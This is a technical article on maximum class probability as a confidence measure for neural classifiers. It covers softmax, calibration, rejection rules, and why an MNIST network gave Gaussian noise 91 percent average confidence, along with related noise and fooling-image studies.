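# Maximum Class Probability as a Confidence Measure, and Its Failure on Gaussian Noise

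## What the maximum class probability is and why it is widely used

The maximum class probability (MCP) is the largest probability that a neural network classifier assigns to any class for a given input. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. Most neural classifiers compute a probability for every class and return the most probable one, and the MCP then also serves as a measure of confidence in that answer. If a network assigns 0.98 to "7", its users will usually accept the answer, but at 0.41 they may pass the image to a person.

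Engineers use maximum class probability (MCP) to detect both a classifier's wrong answers and inputs unlike those in its training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for both tasks, because correctly classified inputs tended to have a higher MCP than misclassified or unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that a digit classifier had an average MCP of 91 percent on pure random noise.

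The measure goes by several names. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) call it the maximum class probability in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, as does Tsiligkaridis (2020) in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*. Hendrycks and Gimpel called it the "maximum softmax probability", which many later papers shorten to MSP. It is also called "softmax response".

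### From image to confidence

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic turn these into ten raw scores, one per digit, known as logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and means nothing by itself. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one, which makes them all positive, and divides by their sum, which makes them add up to one. For an input x and K classes with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

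p(k|x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the confidence measure is

MCP(x) = max_k p(k|x).

The MCP is lowest, at 1/K, when all the logits are equal. It approaches 1 as one logit pulls away from the rest.

Take a network with three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the MCP is 0.936. Adding 3 to every logit gives 7, 4 and 3 and leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, because the extra factor exp(3) appears in both numerator and denominator. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 has a large effect: the top probability rises to about 0.997. The winner is the same and so is the order of the other two, yet the stated chance of an error has fallen from more than 6 percent to less than 0.3 percent. (Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident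 networks, works on this property by dividing all logits by one number.)

If the top logit exceeds the others by d_2, …, d_K, then MCP = 1 / [1 + exp(−d_2) + … + exp(−d_K)]. The MCP therefore depends only on the differences between logits, through their exponentials. In a ten-class network, the MCP is 0.45 when the top logit exceeds each of the others by 2, and 0.94 when it exceeds them by 5. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the fast growth of the exponential as one reason softmax outputs are so often extreme, since a modest change in the logits can shift most of the probability onto one class.

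Computing the MCP takes almost no work beyond the single forward pass that produces the prediction, because it is the largest of the K class probabilities. It requires no retraining, no second model and no examples of the mistakes or strange inputs it should catch. Anyone with access to the output of a softmax classifier can use it, whether the input is a photograph or a sentence. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, count it among the most accessible estimates of uncertainty in deep learning. Its scale is also nearly the same for every classifier, although the minimum depends on the number of classes. An MCP of 0.5 is the lowest possible value for a two-class network, but for a network with a thousand classes it means that one class has as much probability as the other 999 together.

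### Why the number reads as a probability

The softmax turns any logits, even random ones, into positive numbers that add up to one, which gives them the form of probabilities. The reason to treat them as real probabilities is how the network is trained. Bridle (1989), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, modified the output layer of a neural network so that it gave mathematically correct probability distributions, and replaced the usual squared-error score with one based on probabilities. Most classifiers today are trained to minimise such a score, the cross-entropy. For each training example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

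An ambiguous input shows why average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the same scrawl appears many times in the training data, and its writers meant a 1 in 70 percent of cases and a 7 in the other 30 percent. If the network puts probability q on "1" and the rest on "7", its average loss on the scrawl is −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The minimum is at 0.7, the true share, and the loss rises on either side of it. The same holds for any number of classes, because the average cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero only when the two are equal.

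Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved the general result for networks with one output per class, trained towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. If the training loss is cross-entropy or squared error, the outputs estimate the probability of each class given the input. They note that the quality of the estimate depends on the complexity of the network, the amount of training data, and how well those data reflect the true frequencies of classes and inputs. In real image collections hardly any picture occurs twice, so the network has to infer the 70–30 split from similar pictures. A large enough network can instead drive its training loss towards zero by putting nearly all the probability on each picture's label.

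### When to withhold an answer

If the top probability is the chance that the answer is right, a classifier can withhold its answer when that probability is too low. This rule is older than modern neural networks. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. He sought to minimise either the expected loss from the system's decisions or its error rate at a given rejection rate. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

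Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule in its modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for a refusal, where c is less than one half. The average penalty is then 1 − MCP for answering and c for refusing, so the classifier should answer when the MCP is above 1 − c and refuse otherwise.

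A bank that reads handwritten amounts by machine might pay 10 euros to correct a misread digit and 50 cents to have a clerk type the digit in. Relative to an error, a refusal costs c = 0.05, so the threshold is 0.95. An answer with the MCP of 0.936 from the earlier example has an expected cost of about 64 cents, so the bank should send that digit to the clerk. With the doubled logits, the MCP is 0.997 and the expected cost is about 3 cents, so the machine should answer. The top-ranked class is the same in both cases, so whether the bank saves or loses money depends on which probability is correct.

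The rule tolerates some error in the probabilities, because an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

Often no one can assign a cost to refusing an input. A hospital may prefer to set a maximum error rate and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible within it, or to set the share of cases the classifier must answer and minimize the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as the one with explicit costs: accept an input when its expected error is below a threshold, refuse it when the error is above, and, if necessary, choose at random with a set probability when the two are equal. They also proved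 that a score need not equal the expected error to work in such a rule, provided that it puts inputs in the same order. A user can then find the right threshold for the score from labelled examples. The MCP could therefore be a good basis for rejection even if its values are wrong as probabilities.

At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Garris and Wilson (1992) tested a confidence threshold in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*. They ran a digit classifier on 2,100 handwritten forms, with room for 273,000 digits in all, and rejected every answer whose winning output fell below a cut-off. With no rejections, the classifier was right 94.1 percent of the time. Rejecting the least confident 10 percent of answers raised accuracy on the rest to 97.8 percent, and rejecting 20 percent raised it to 98.7 percent. About 5.9 of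 every 100 digits were wrong at the start, and the first 10 rejections removed about 4 of these errors along with about 6 correct answers. Later rejections caught errors less often. Even in the most confident half of the answers, 0.8 percent were wrong, so some errors had winning outputs as high as those of ordinary correct answers.

Garris and Wilson had expected a more elaborate method to do better. They trained a second network to predict from all ten outputs whether an answer was right, using 7,500 correct and 7,500 incorrect cases from the same forms on which they later tested it. Even with this advantage, it only matched the threshold up to 15 percent rejection and did slightly worse beyond 20 percent. When the classifier was right, the winning output was typically close to 1 and the other nine close to 0, so the second network had little to learn from them. The threshold also takes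 less computation, since it needs only one comparison, while the second network adds two matrix multiplications. The classifier's winning output was a forerunner of the MCP, and similar thresholds are still in use. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the largest class probability as its score for refusing an answer.

### What the reading takes for granted

Treating the MCP as the probability that the prediction is correct assumes that the network's estimated probabilities are accurate for the given input and that the input belongs to one of the K classes.

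Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals if the class probabilities are exactly known. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, examined what happens when this first assumption fails. They constructed a case with two overlapping classes in which the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. A threshold strict enough for the first class then refuses good answers in the second, and no single threshold is right for both. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at equal rates of refusal. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels on which they measured accuracy. This favours the method with more thresholds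 to adjust, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it does not affect the argument from the constructed case.

The second assumption is built into the softmax. Its outputs must add up to one over the K classes, so none of the probability can go to "none of these". A classifier without a reject option therefore has to assign one of its classes to every image, whatever the image shows. In the experiment by Garris and Wilson, the software that cut the forms into single characters sometimes split a digit in two. When it split a 4, the classifier classified one piece as a 6 and the other as a 1. When the software ran a 5 and a 6 together, the classifier labeled the pair as a 7.

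Training does not teach the network to spread probability evenly, and so give an MCP near 1/K, when an input resembles none of the classes. The cross-entropy has terms only for the training examples, all of which belong to one of the classes, so it leaves the outputs for other inputs unconstrained. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have served as a warning sign. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −96, −99 and −100, so even if a network gave uniformly low scores to unfamiliar inputs, the MCP would not reflect it.

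Even perfectly accurate class probabilities would not show whether an input is unusual. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given x is p(x|k)P(k) / p(x), where p(x|k) is how common inputs like x are within the class, P(k) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how common such inputs are overall. Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how rare the input is. Suppose x must belong to one of two equally common classes, whose densities at x are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. Then x is extremely unusual for both classes, but the correct probability of the first is still 99 percent.

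The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for refusing to answer. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs in regions where the model cannot recover the right label, for instance because classes overlap. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training data. Pearce and colleagues illustrate the difference with a digit classifier: a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and a picture of clothing is unfamiliar. Standard neural classifiers model the probability of a label given an input but not how common the input is, so Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that these classifiers allow only ambiguity rejection. This is right about what the training objective guarantees but too strong as a prediction about real networks, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar inputs tend to have a lower MCP than familiar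 ones, even when the networks were not trained to produce this difference.

### Calibration, ranking and the two detection tasks

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is one of two separate ways to judge a confidence score. A classifier's MCP is calibrated if, for every value s, a share s of the answers given with an MCP of s is correct. For example, 90 percent of the answers with an MCP of 0.9 should be correct. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers.

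A score ranks well if the inputs a user should accept score higher than those the user should reject, whatever the exact values are. The common measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen input to be accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen input to be rejected. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100 percent. Suppose three right answers have MCPs of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong answers have MCPs of 0.80 and 0.60. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 83 percent. Squaring every score would ruin any calibration but wouldn't change the AUROC, because the order would stay the same.

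Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the AUROC because it does not depend on a particular threshold and because plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. For example, if a classifier is right 98 percent of the time, a detector that approves every answer is also right 98 percent of the time, even though it catches none of the classifier's errors.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, five right with an MCP of 0.99 and five wrong with an MCP of 0.95. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 100 percent, and a cut-off at 0.97 removes all the errors. Yet the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.5. With bins 0.1 wide, all ten answers fall into the top bin, and the expected calibration error is 0.47. A user who took the scores as probabilities and applied Chow's threshold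 of 0.8 would accept all ten answers. A classifier that is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer an MCP of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50 percent because all its answers have the same score.

The two properties can conflict outside such toy cases. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for improving calibration made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, since they often brought average confidence into line with accuracy without widening the gap between the two groups. Corbière and colleagues criticize the MCP's ranking because the measure always takes the largest probability, even when it belongs to the wrong class. If the true class in the three-class example were the second, the network would have assigned it a probability of only 0.047, but the MCP would still be 0.936.

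Researchers test the ranking on two tasks. In error detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, all inputs are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. The score should rank the classifier's right answers above its wrong ones. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, some inputs come from a different source, such as random noise or objects of a class the network never trained on. The score should rank the in-distribution inputs above these.

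Good performance on error detection does not ensure good performance on OOD detection, or vice versa, because in-distribution mistakes should score low for the first task but above OOD inputs for the second. For example, a misread digit might have an MCP of 0.55 and a noise image an MCP of 0.80. The digit's low score is right for error detection but wrong for OOD detection, where a real digit should rank above noise. Zhu and colleagues argue that a deployed system should refuse both inputs, and that a good confidence score should therefore rank correctly classified inputs above both misread and unfamiliar ones.

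## The 2016 experiment: a digit classifier shown Gaussian noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MCP on error detection and OOD detection with the same small digit classifier. They trained it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and in greyscale. Then they gave it images that contained no digits, including Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The average MCP on the noise was 91 percent. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90 percent, which means that a digit image had a higher MCP than a noise image about nine times out of ten.

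### The network and the noise

The network is fully connected, meaning each unit receives the outputs of all the units in the layer before it. The 784 pixel values feed three hidden layers of 256 units each, and a final layer computes the ten logits, for a total of about 335,000 adjustable weights. The hidden units are Gaussian error linear units (GELUs). A GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so it turns 3 into 2.996, 1 into 0.84, −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004. It behaves much like the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged, but it is smooth at zero, where the ReLU has a corner.

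Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the network for 30 epochs, or passes through the training digits, with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They also published the experiment as a notebook, which contains the program and its output, and the copy on notebook.community gives the other settings. The program processes the digits in batches of 128, with a step size of 0.001 for the first 20 epochs and 0.0001 for the last ten, and adds a slight penalty on large weights. It trains on all 60,000 digits, with none set aside for validation. The network made no errors on the training digits during the last six epochs, so in that period it could lower its cross-entropy only by raising the probabilities of labels that it already got right.

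The paper describes the noise only as "random normal noise". The notebook draws 10,000 images of 784 values each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and passes them to the network without clipping or rescaling. In a comment beside this line, the authors warn that detection will fail if the scale is 100, because such noise puts too much "energy" into the network. They call that case unrealistic.

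### A high average and a good ranking

The final version of the paper compares Gaussian noise with four other kinds of image. Uniform noise has pixel values drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and notMNIST contains letters in printed typefaces. The fourth kind comes from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, here converted to grey and resized. For comparison, the last row gives the AUROC for detecting misclassified digits.

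| Images given to the digit classifier | Mean MCP (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 91 | 90 |
| Uniform noise | 83 | 99 |
| notMNIST letters | 92 | 85 |
| Omniglot characters | 86 | 96 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 87 | 95 |
| Misclassified digits | 86 | 97 |

A noise image contains no digit, so 91 percent makes no sense as the probability that the network's answer is right. On real digits, the same kind of network was close to calibrated overall. In the notebook, its average MCP on the test digits was 99.5 percent and its accuracy was 98.5 percent. A developer who checked confidence only on test digits would therefore have had little warning that the network would also be confident on noise.

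The ranking is good because digits score even higher than the noise. In the notebook, the average MCP was 0.998 for correctly classified digits and 0.917 for noise, so a threshold just below 1 keeps most digits and rejects much of the noise. An AUROC of 90 percent means that, at some threshold, the share of noise rejected exceeds the share of digits rejected by more than 50 percentage points. If this gap never exceeded 50 points, the AUROC could be at most 87.5 percent.

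Such a threshold has to come from data that include noise, or at least from the scores of real digits. A threshold derived from costs by Chow's rule would do much worse. A refusal cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, and at least 58 percent of the noise images in the notebook would pass it. If more than 42 percent had scored 0.8 or less, the average score could not have been as high as 0.917.

### What the average hides

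An average of 91 percent does not mean that every noise image scored about 91 percent. The notebook gives the standard deviations as well as the means:

| Images | Mean MCP | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified digits | 0.998 | 0.026 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.917 | 0.144 |
| Misclassified digits | 0.848 | 0.178 |

The MCP cannot exceed 1, and the mean for noise is only 0.083 below that limit, much less than one standard deviation. The scores must therefore be skewed, with many near 1, almost as high as for a clear digit, and a tail of much lower ones. For example, if three quarters of the noise images had an MCP of 1.00 and the rest had an MCP of 0.67, the mean would be 0.92 and the standard deviation 0.14. The real scores surely vary more smoothly, but the example gives an idea of the proportions.

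On average, the network was more confident about noise than about the digits it misread. The notebook gives two AUROCs for Gaussian noise: 89.1 percent against correctly classified digits and 88.3 percent against all test digits. The second is an average of the AUROCs for correctly classified digits (98.52 percent of the test set) and misread digits (1.48 percent), weighted by those shares. The AUROC for misread digits against noise must therefore be about 33 percent, which means that a noise image received higher confidence than a misread digit about two times in three.

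This order does no harm in a system that should refuse both misread digits and noise. It matters to anyone who wants to know why the system refused an input, for instance to send misread digits to a clerk and discard noise, because the MCP does not rank the two groups in the right order.

The published AUROCs probably exclude misclassified digits. The paper defines the in-distribution group as the correctly classified test images in one place and as all test images in another. But for all five kinds of unfamiliar image, the figures in the first version of the paper match the notebook's results for correctly classified digits. Including the misclassified digits changes the AUROC for Gaussian noise by less than one point because there are so few of them.

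Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested error detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. On MNIST, the classifier's test error was 1.69 percent, the AUROC for error detection was 97 percent, and the average MCP of the wrong answers was 86 percent. The same three figures were 4.96, 93 and 80 percent on CIFAR-10, and 20.7, 87 and 66 percent on CIFAR-100.

The AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare, so the paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of errors among the answers that the detector flags, averaged over thresholds. On MNIST it was 48 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for flagging at random. A person who checked the flagged digits would find far more errors than in a random sample, but many of the flagged answers would be correct.

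### How the figure changed between two versions of the paper

In the introduction to the 7 October 2016 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave Gaussian noise an average MCP of 98 percent. In the final version, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, the average for the same classifier and noise is 77 percent, and the introduction cites the MNIST result of 91 percent instead.

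| Training data and unfamiliar images | First version: mean MCP, AUROC (%) | Final version: mean MCP, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 98, 84 | 77, 97 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 76, 84 | 77, 88 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs of scenes | 79, 94 | 72, 95 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of scenes | 69, 80 | 56, 91 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 92, 89 | 91, 90 |
| MNIST, uniform noise | 88, 99 | 83, 99 |

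The CIFAR networks changed between the two versions of the paper. Both versions use wide residual networks with 40 layers, which are image classifiers in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. The later networks are twice as wide and were trained for 50 epochs instead of 31. The final version also specifies GELU units, while the first version does not. On CIFAR-10, the test error fell only from 5.77 to 4.96 percent, while the average MCP on noise fell by 21 points. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell further, from 25.1 to 20.7 percent, but the MCP on noise rose by one point. Better accuracy on ordinary images therefore did not reliably come with lower confidence on noise. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear whether width, training time, the type of unit or chance caused the drop in MCP on CIFAR-10.

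The final CIFAR results also show that average confidence on noise does not determine how well the MCP ranks test images above noise. Gaussian noise had an average MCP of 77 percent in both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but the AUROC was 97 percent for CIFAR-10 and 88 percent for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network has ten times as many classes and makes about four times as many errors, so it is probably less confident on its own test images, which makes them harder to distinguish from noise at 77 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that if the MCP were a direct measure of confidence, the network with 100 classes should have spread its probability more evenly.

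The MNIST figures for Gaussian noise are steadier. The notebook's network had a test error of 1.48 percent, the same as in the paper's first version. The final version has 1.69 percent, so its figures come from a different training run, even though both versions describe the same MNIST recipe. In a second notebook, hosted on notebook.community as *MNIST Abnormality Module*, the authors trained another network of the same size to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, for a separate detector that they also propose. This network had an error of 1.46 percent. Its average MCP on Gaussian noise was 93 percent, with an AUROC of 88 percent against correctly classified digits.

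The three trained networks gave maximum class probabilities of 91, 92 and 93 percent on Gaussian noise, and 83, 88 and 71 percent on uniform noise. The AUROC for uniform noise was about 99 percent each time, because even 88 percent is far below the maximum class probability for most digits. A repeat of the experiment should give about 91 percent on Gaussian noise, but its result on uniform noise may differ considerably from the published figure.

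### How unlike a digit the noise is

MNIST pixels run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. A standard normal variable falls in that range only 34 percent of the time, so about two thirds of the pixel values in the noise are impossible in a real digit image. Half of all the values are below 0, and 16 percent are above 1.

The noise images are also much longer than the digits as vectors. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its 784 squared pixel values. The squares of standard normal values average 1, so a noise image has a length of about √784 = 28, and nearly all the noise images have lengths between 26 and 30. *MNIST mean and std*, a DeepLearning.AI forum post that includes the code for the calculation, gives a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 for the training pixels. Their average square is therefore 0.1307² + 0.3081² = 0.112, and a typical training digit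 has a length of √(784 × 0.112), or about 9.4. The pixel statistics in Machine Learning Mastery's *how to evaluate pixel scaling methods for image classification* give a typical length of about 9.5 for the test digits.

So a noise image is about three times as long as a digit. It is also usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given digit, because the positive and negative noise values mostly cancel when multiplied by the digit's pixels and added up. Two digits form an angle of at most 90 degrees, since neither has negative pixels, and the angle is less than 90 degrees whenever their ink overlaps.

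Uniform noise lies between digits and Gaussian noise. All its values are possible pixel values, and its length is about 16. Its average MCP is lower than that of Gaussian noise, which fits the tendency of networks with nearly linear units to become more confident as inputs grow longer. But the comparison does not isolate length, because the average pixel value also differs, at 0.5 for uniform noise and 0 for Gaussian noise. By the same tendency, Gaussian noise of scale 100, with a length of about 2,800, would drive the MCP towards 1 for almost every image and leave no gap between noise and digits. The paper sets this case aside as unrealistic, but noise of scale 1 is also unrealistic, though less so, because it includes negative pixel values, which no scanner produces.

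In other experiments, "standard normal noise" can mean a different test. Many programs standardise the digits before training by subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel value and dividing by 0.3081. This gives the typical digit a length of 28, the same as the noise. In the original pixel units, standard normal noise for such a network has a typical length of only 9.4, and about a third of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Results from two papers on "Gaussian noise" and MNIST are comparable only if both papers state how they scaled the digits.

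### Earlier findings of the same kind

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported almost the same test two years before Hendrycks and Gimpel. The paper is mainly about adversarial examples, ordinary images with small changes chosen to make a network fail, but an appendix covers "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would assign to none of the classes. Goodfellow et al. gave several MNIST classifiers 10,000 images drawn from the same standard normal distribution and counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5.

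| Classifier | Noise images counted as errors (%) | Average confidence on those errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35 | 92.8 |
| Maxout network with ten independent outputs | 68 | 87.9 |
| Softmax regression | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Radial basis function network | 0 | none |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. The average confidence of 92.8 percent covers only the 98.35 percent of images with an MCP above 0.5. The rest had an MCP between 0.1, the minimum for ten classes, and 0.5, so the average over all 10,000 images must lie between about 91 and 92 percent. This is within a point of the later figure, which came from a network with a different architecture. The closeness may be luck, but it makes it unlikely that the 2016 result was a quirk of GELUs or of one training run.

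Replacing the softmax with ten independent outputs, each a yes-or-no judgement about one digit, reduced the error rate on the noise from 98 to 68 percent. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be close to zero, so the forced choice among the digits accounts for part of the failure, but most of it remains. The failure does not require hidden layers either, since softmax regression, which computes its logits directly from the pixels, still made errors on 60 percent of the noise.

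The radial basis function network made no errors on the noise. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre, so anything far from all the centres gets a low score for every class. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the network's average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6 percent, and that units of this kind generalise poorly because their output changes too much with the usual variation between images of the same thing. They had difficulty training deeper networks with similar units. They did train a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise with no loss of accuracy on digits, but it still made errors on noise with a small deliberate adjustment.

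The confident answers were concentrated in a few classes. Of the maxout network's errors on noise, 45.3 percent were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. A CIFAR-10 classifier made errors on 93.4 percent of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4 percent. It labelled about half of these images as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. The labels would be more even if noise fell at random into regions belonging to different classes, so the skew suggests that, for each network, a few classes take up most of the space far from the training data.

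Goodfellow and colleagues counted confident answers but did not compare them with the scores of real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel added that comparison, which changes the practical conclusion because a classifier can have an average confidence above 90 percent on noise and still give most of it lower confidence than it gives digits.

In the same month, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described images that people cannot recognise but that networks label with near certainty. An evolutionary algorithm started from random static, made small random changes to the pixels, and kept a changed image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had received. The images were therefore selected for high confidence rather than drawn at random. One of the networks was LeNet, a convolutional digit classifier with a test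 error of 0.94 percent. Within 50 generations, the algorithm had produced static for each of the ten digits that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

This result differs from the noise experiments on ranking, because an MCP of 99.99 percent is as high as that of a clear digit, and no threshold would catch these images without also refusing many good ones. However, the algorithm searched for them, so their existence does not show that a network will meet them by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues considered such a search unnecessary for finding confident mistakes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, since ordinary noise already causes them, but they acknowledged that finding an image for one particular class is harder. On CIFAR-10, they drew a noise image and changed it by one step in the direction that raised the probability of the chosen class, which succeeded 75.3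 percent of the time on average over the ten classes.

Static was far less effective against a larger classifier. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the classes was only 21.59 percent, although 45 classes had static images that scored 99 percent or more. When the algorithm could build images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, the median rose to 88.11 percent in a quarter of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that some classes were hard to imitate because more training data may make a network harder to fool, or because it is difficult to get a high score for one breed of dog when dozens of similar breeds share the probability. The second reason applies to any softmax with many closely related classes, whereas a digit classifier has only ten classes.

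### How far one network and one kind of noise can carry

If the MCP were the probability of a correct answer for every possible input, no network could average 91 percent on images without digits. A small network with ordinary training did so in this experiment, which refutes the general claim, and the earlier maxout result independently refutes it too. The experiment does not establish how large the failure is in other networks. The paper gives one figure per pairing, with no spread over repeated training runs, and its CIFAR-10 result fell from 98 to 77 percent with a different network.

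Gaussian noise is too easy a detection test in one respect. A program could separate it perfectly from MNIST digits by rejecting every image with a pixel value below 0 or above 1, because the chance that all 784 values of a noise image fall within that range is about 1 in 10³⁶⁶. An AUROC of 90 percent is poor compared with this rule, which needs no neural network. However, the rule is useless against unfamiliar images from a real camera or scanner, so a detector's success on noise is little evidence of how well it would do on such images.

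The notMNIST row is more relevant to practice, because a machine that reads forms will sometimes encounter printed letters, which have valid pixel values and clean strokes. The digit classifier's confidence on these letters was 92 percent, slightly higher than on noise, and the AUROC was worse, at 85 percent. Some of this confidence is understandable, since the set contains the letters A to J, and in many typefaces a capital I is the same vertical stroke as a handwritten 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the Omniglot alphabets whose characters look like digits, and the AUROC on the remaining ones was 96 percent.

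## Mathematical explanations of high confidence far from the training data

A ten-class network needs only a modest gap between its logits to give an MCP of 91 percent. If one logit exceeds nine equal ones by d, then

MCP = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−d)).

The MCP is 0.10 when d = 0, 0.50 when d = 2.20, 0.91 when d = 4.51 and 0.999 when d = 9.02. Doubling the lead from 4.51 to 9.02 reduces the combined probability of the other nine classes from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. The formula can also be used to compare digits with noise. In the 2016 experiment, correctly classified digits had an average MCP of 0.998, which corresponds to a lead of about 8.4. An image with a lead of 4.51, little more than half as large, still has an MCP of 0.91.

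Training increases the leads. For a digit with lead d, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + 9e^(−d)), which is 0.094 at a lead of 4.51 and 0.001 at 9.02, and stays above zero for every finite lead. Once a network classifies all its training digits correctly, as the 2016 network did in its last six epochs, multiplying the weights and biases of the final layer by any factor above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. Only the penalty on large weights and the end of training limit the leads. The same multiplication also increases the leads on every other input. Since the loss has no term for noise, a network can become more confident about noise as a by-product of becoming more confident about digits.

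### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling almost any input by a large enough factor makes a ReLU network assign a probability close to 1 to some class. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling.

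In the proof, each ReLU unit is either off (giving zero) or on for any given input. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, meaning the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

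Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by α. As α grows, the point αx moves along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Each logit is then a straight line in α with slope v_k·x. If class m has the steepest slope, then for large α

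MCP(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp[−α(v_m·x − v_k·x) + a_k − a_m]).

Every difference of slopes in this sum is positive, so every exponent tends to minus infinity and the MCP tends to 1.

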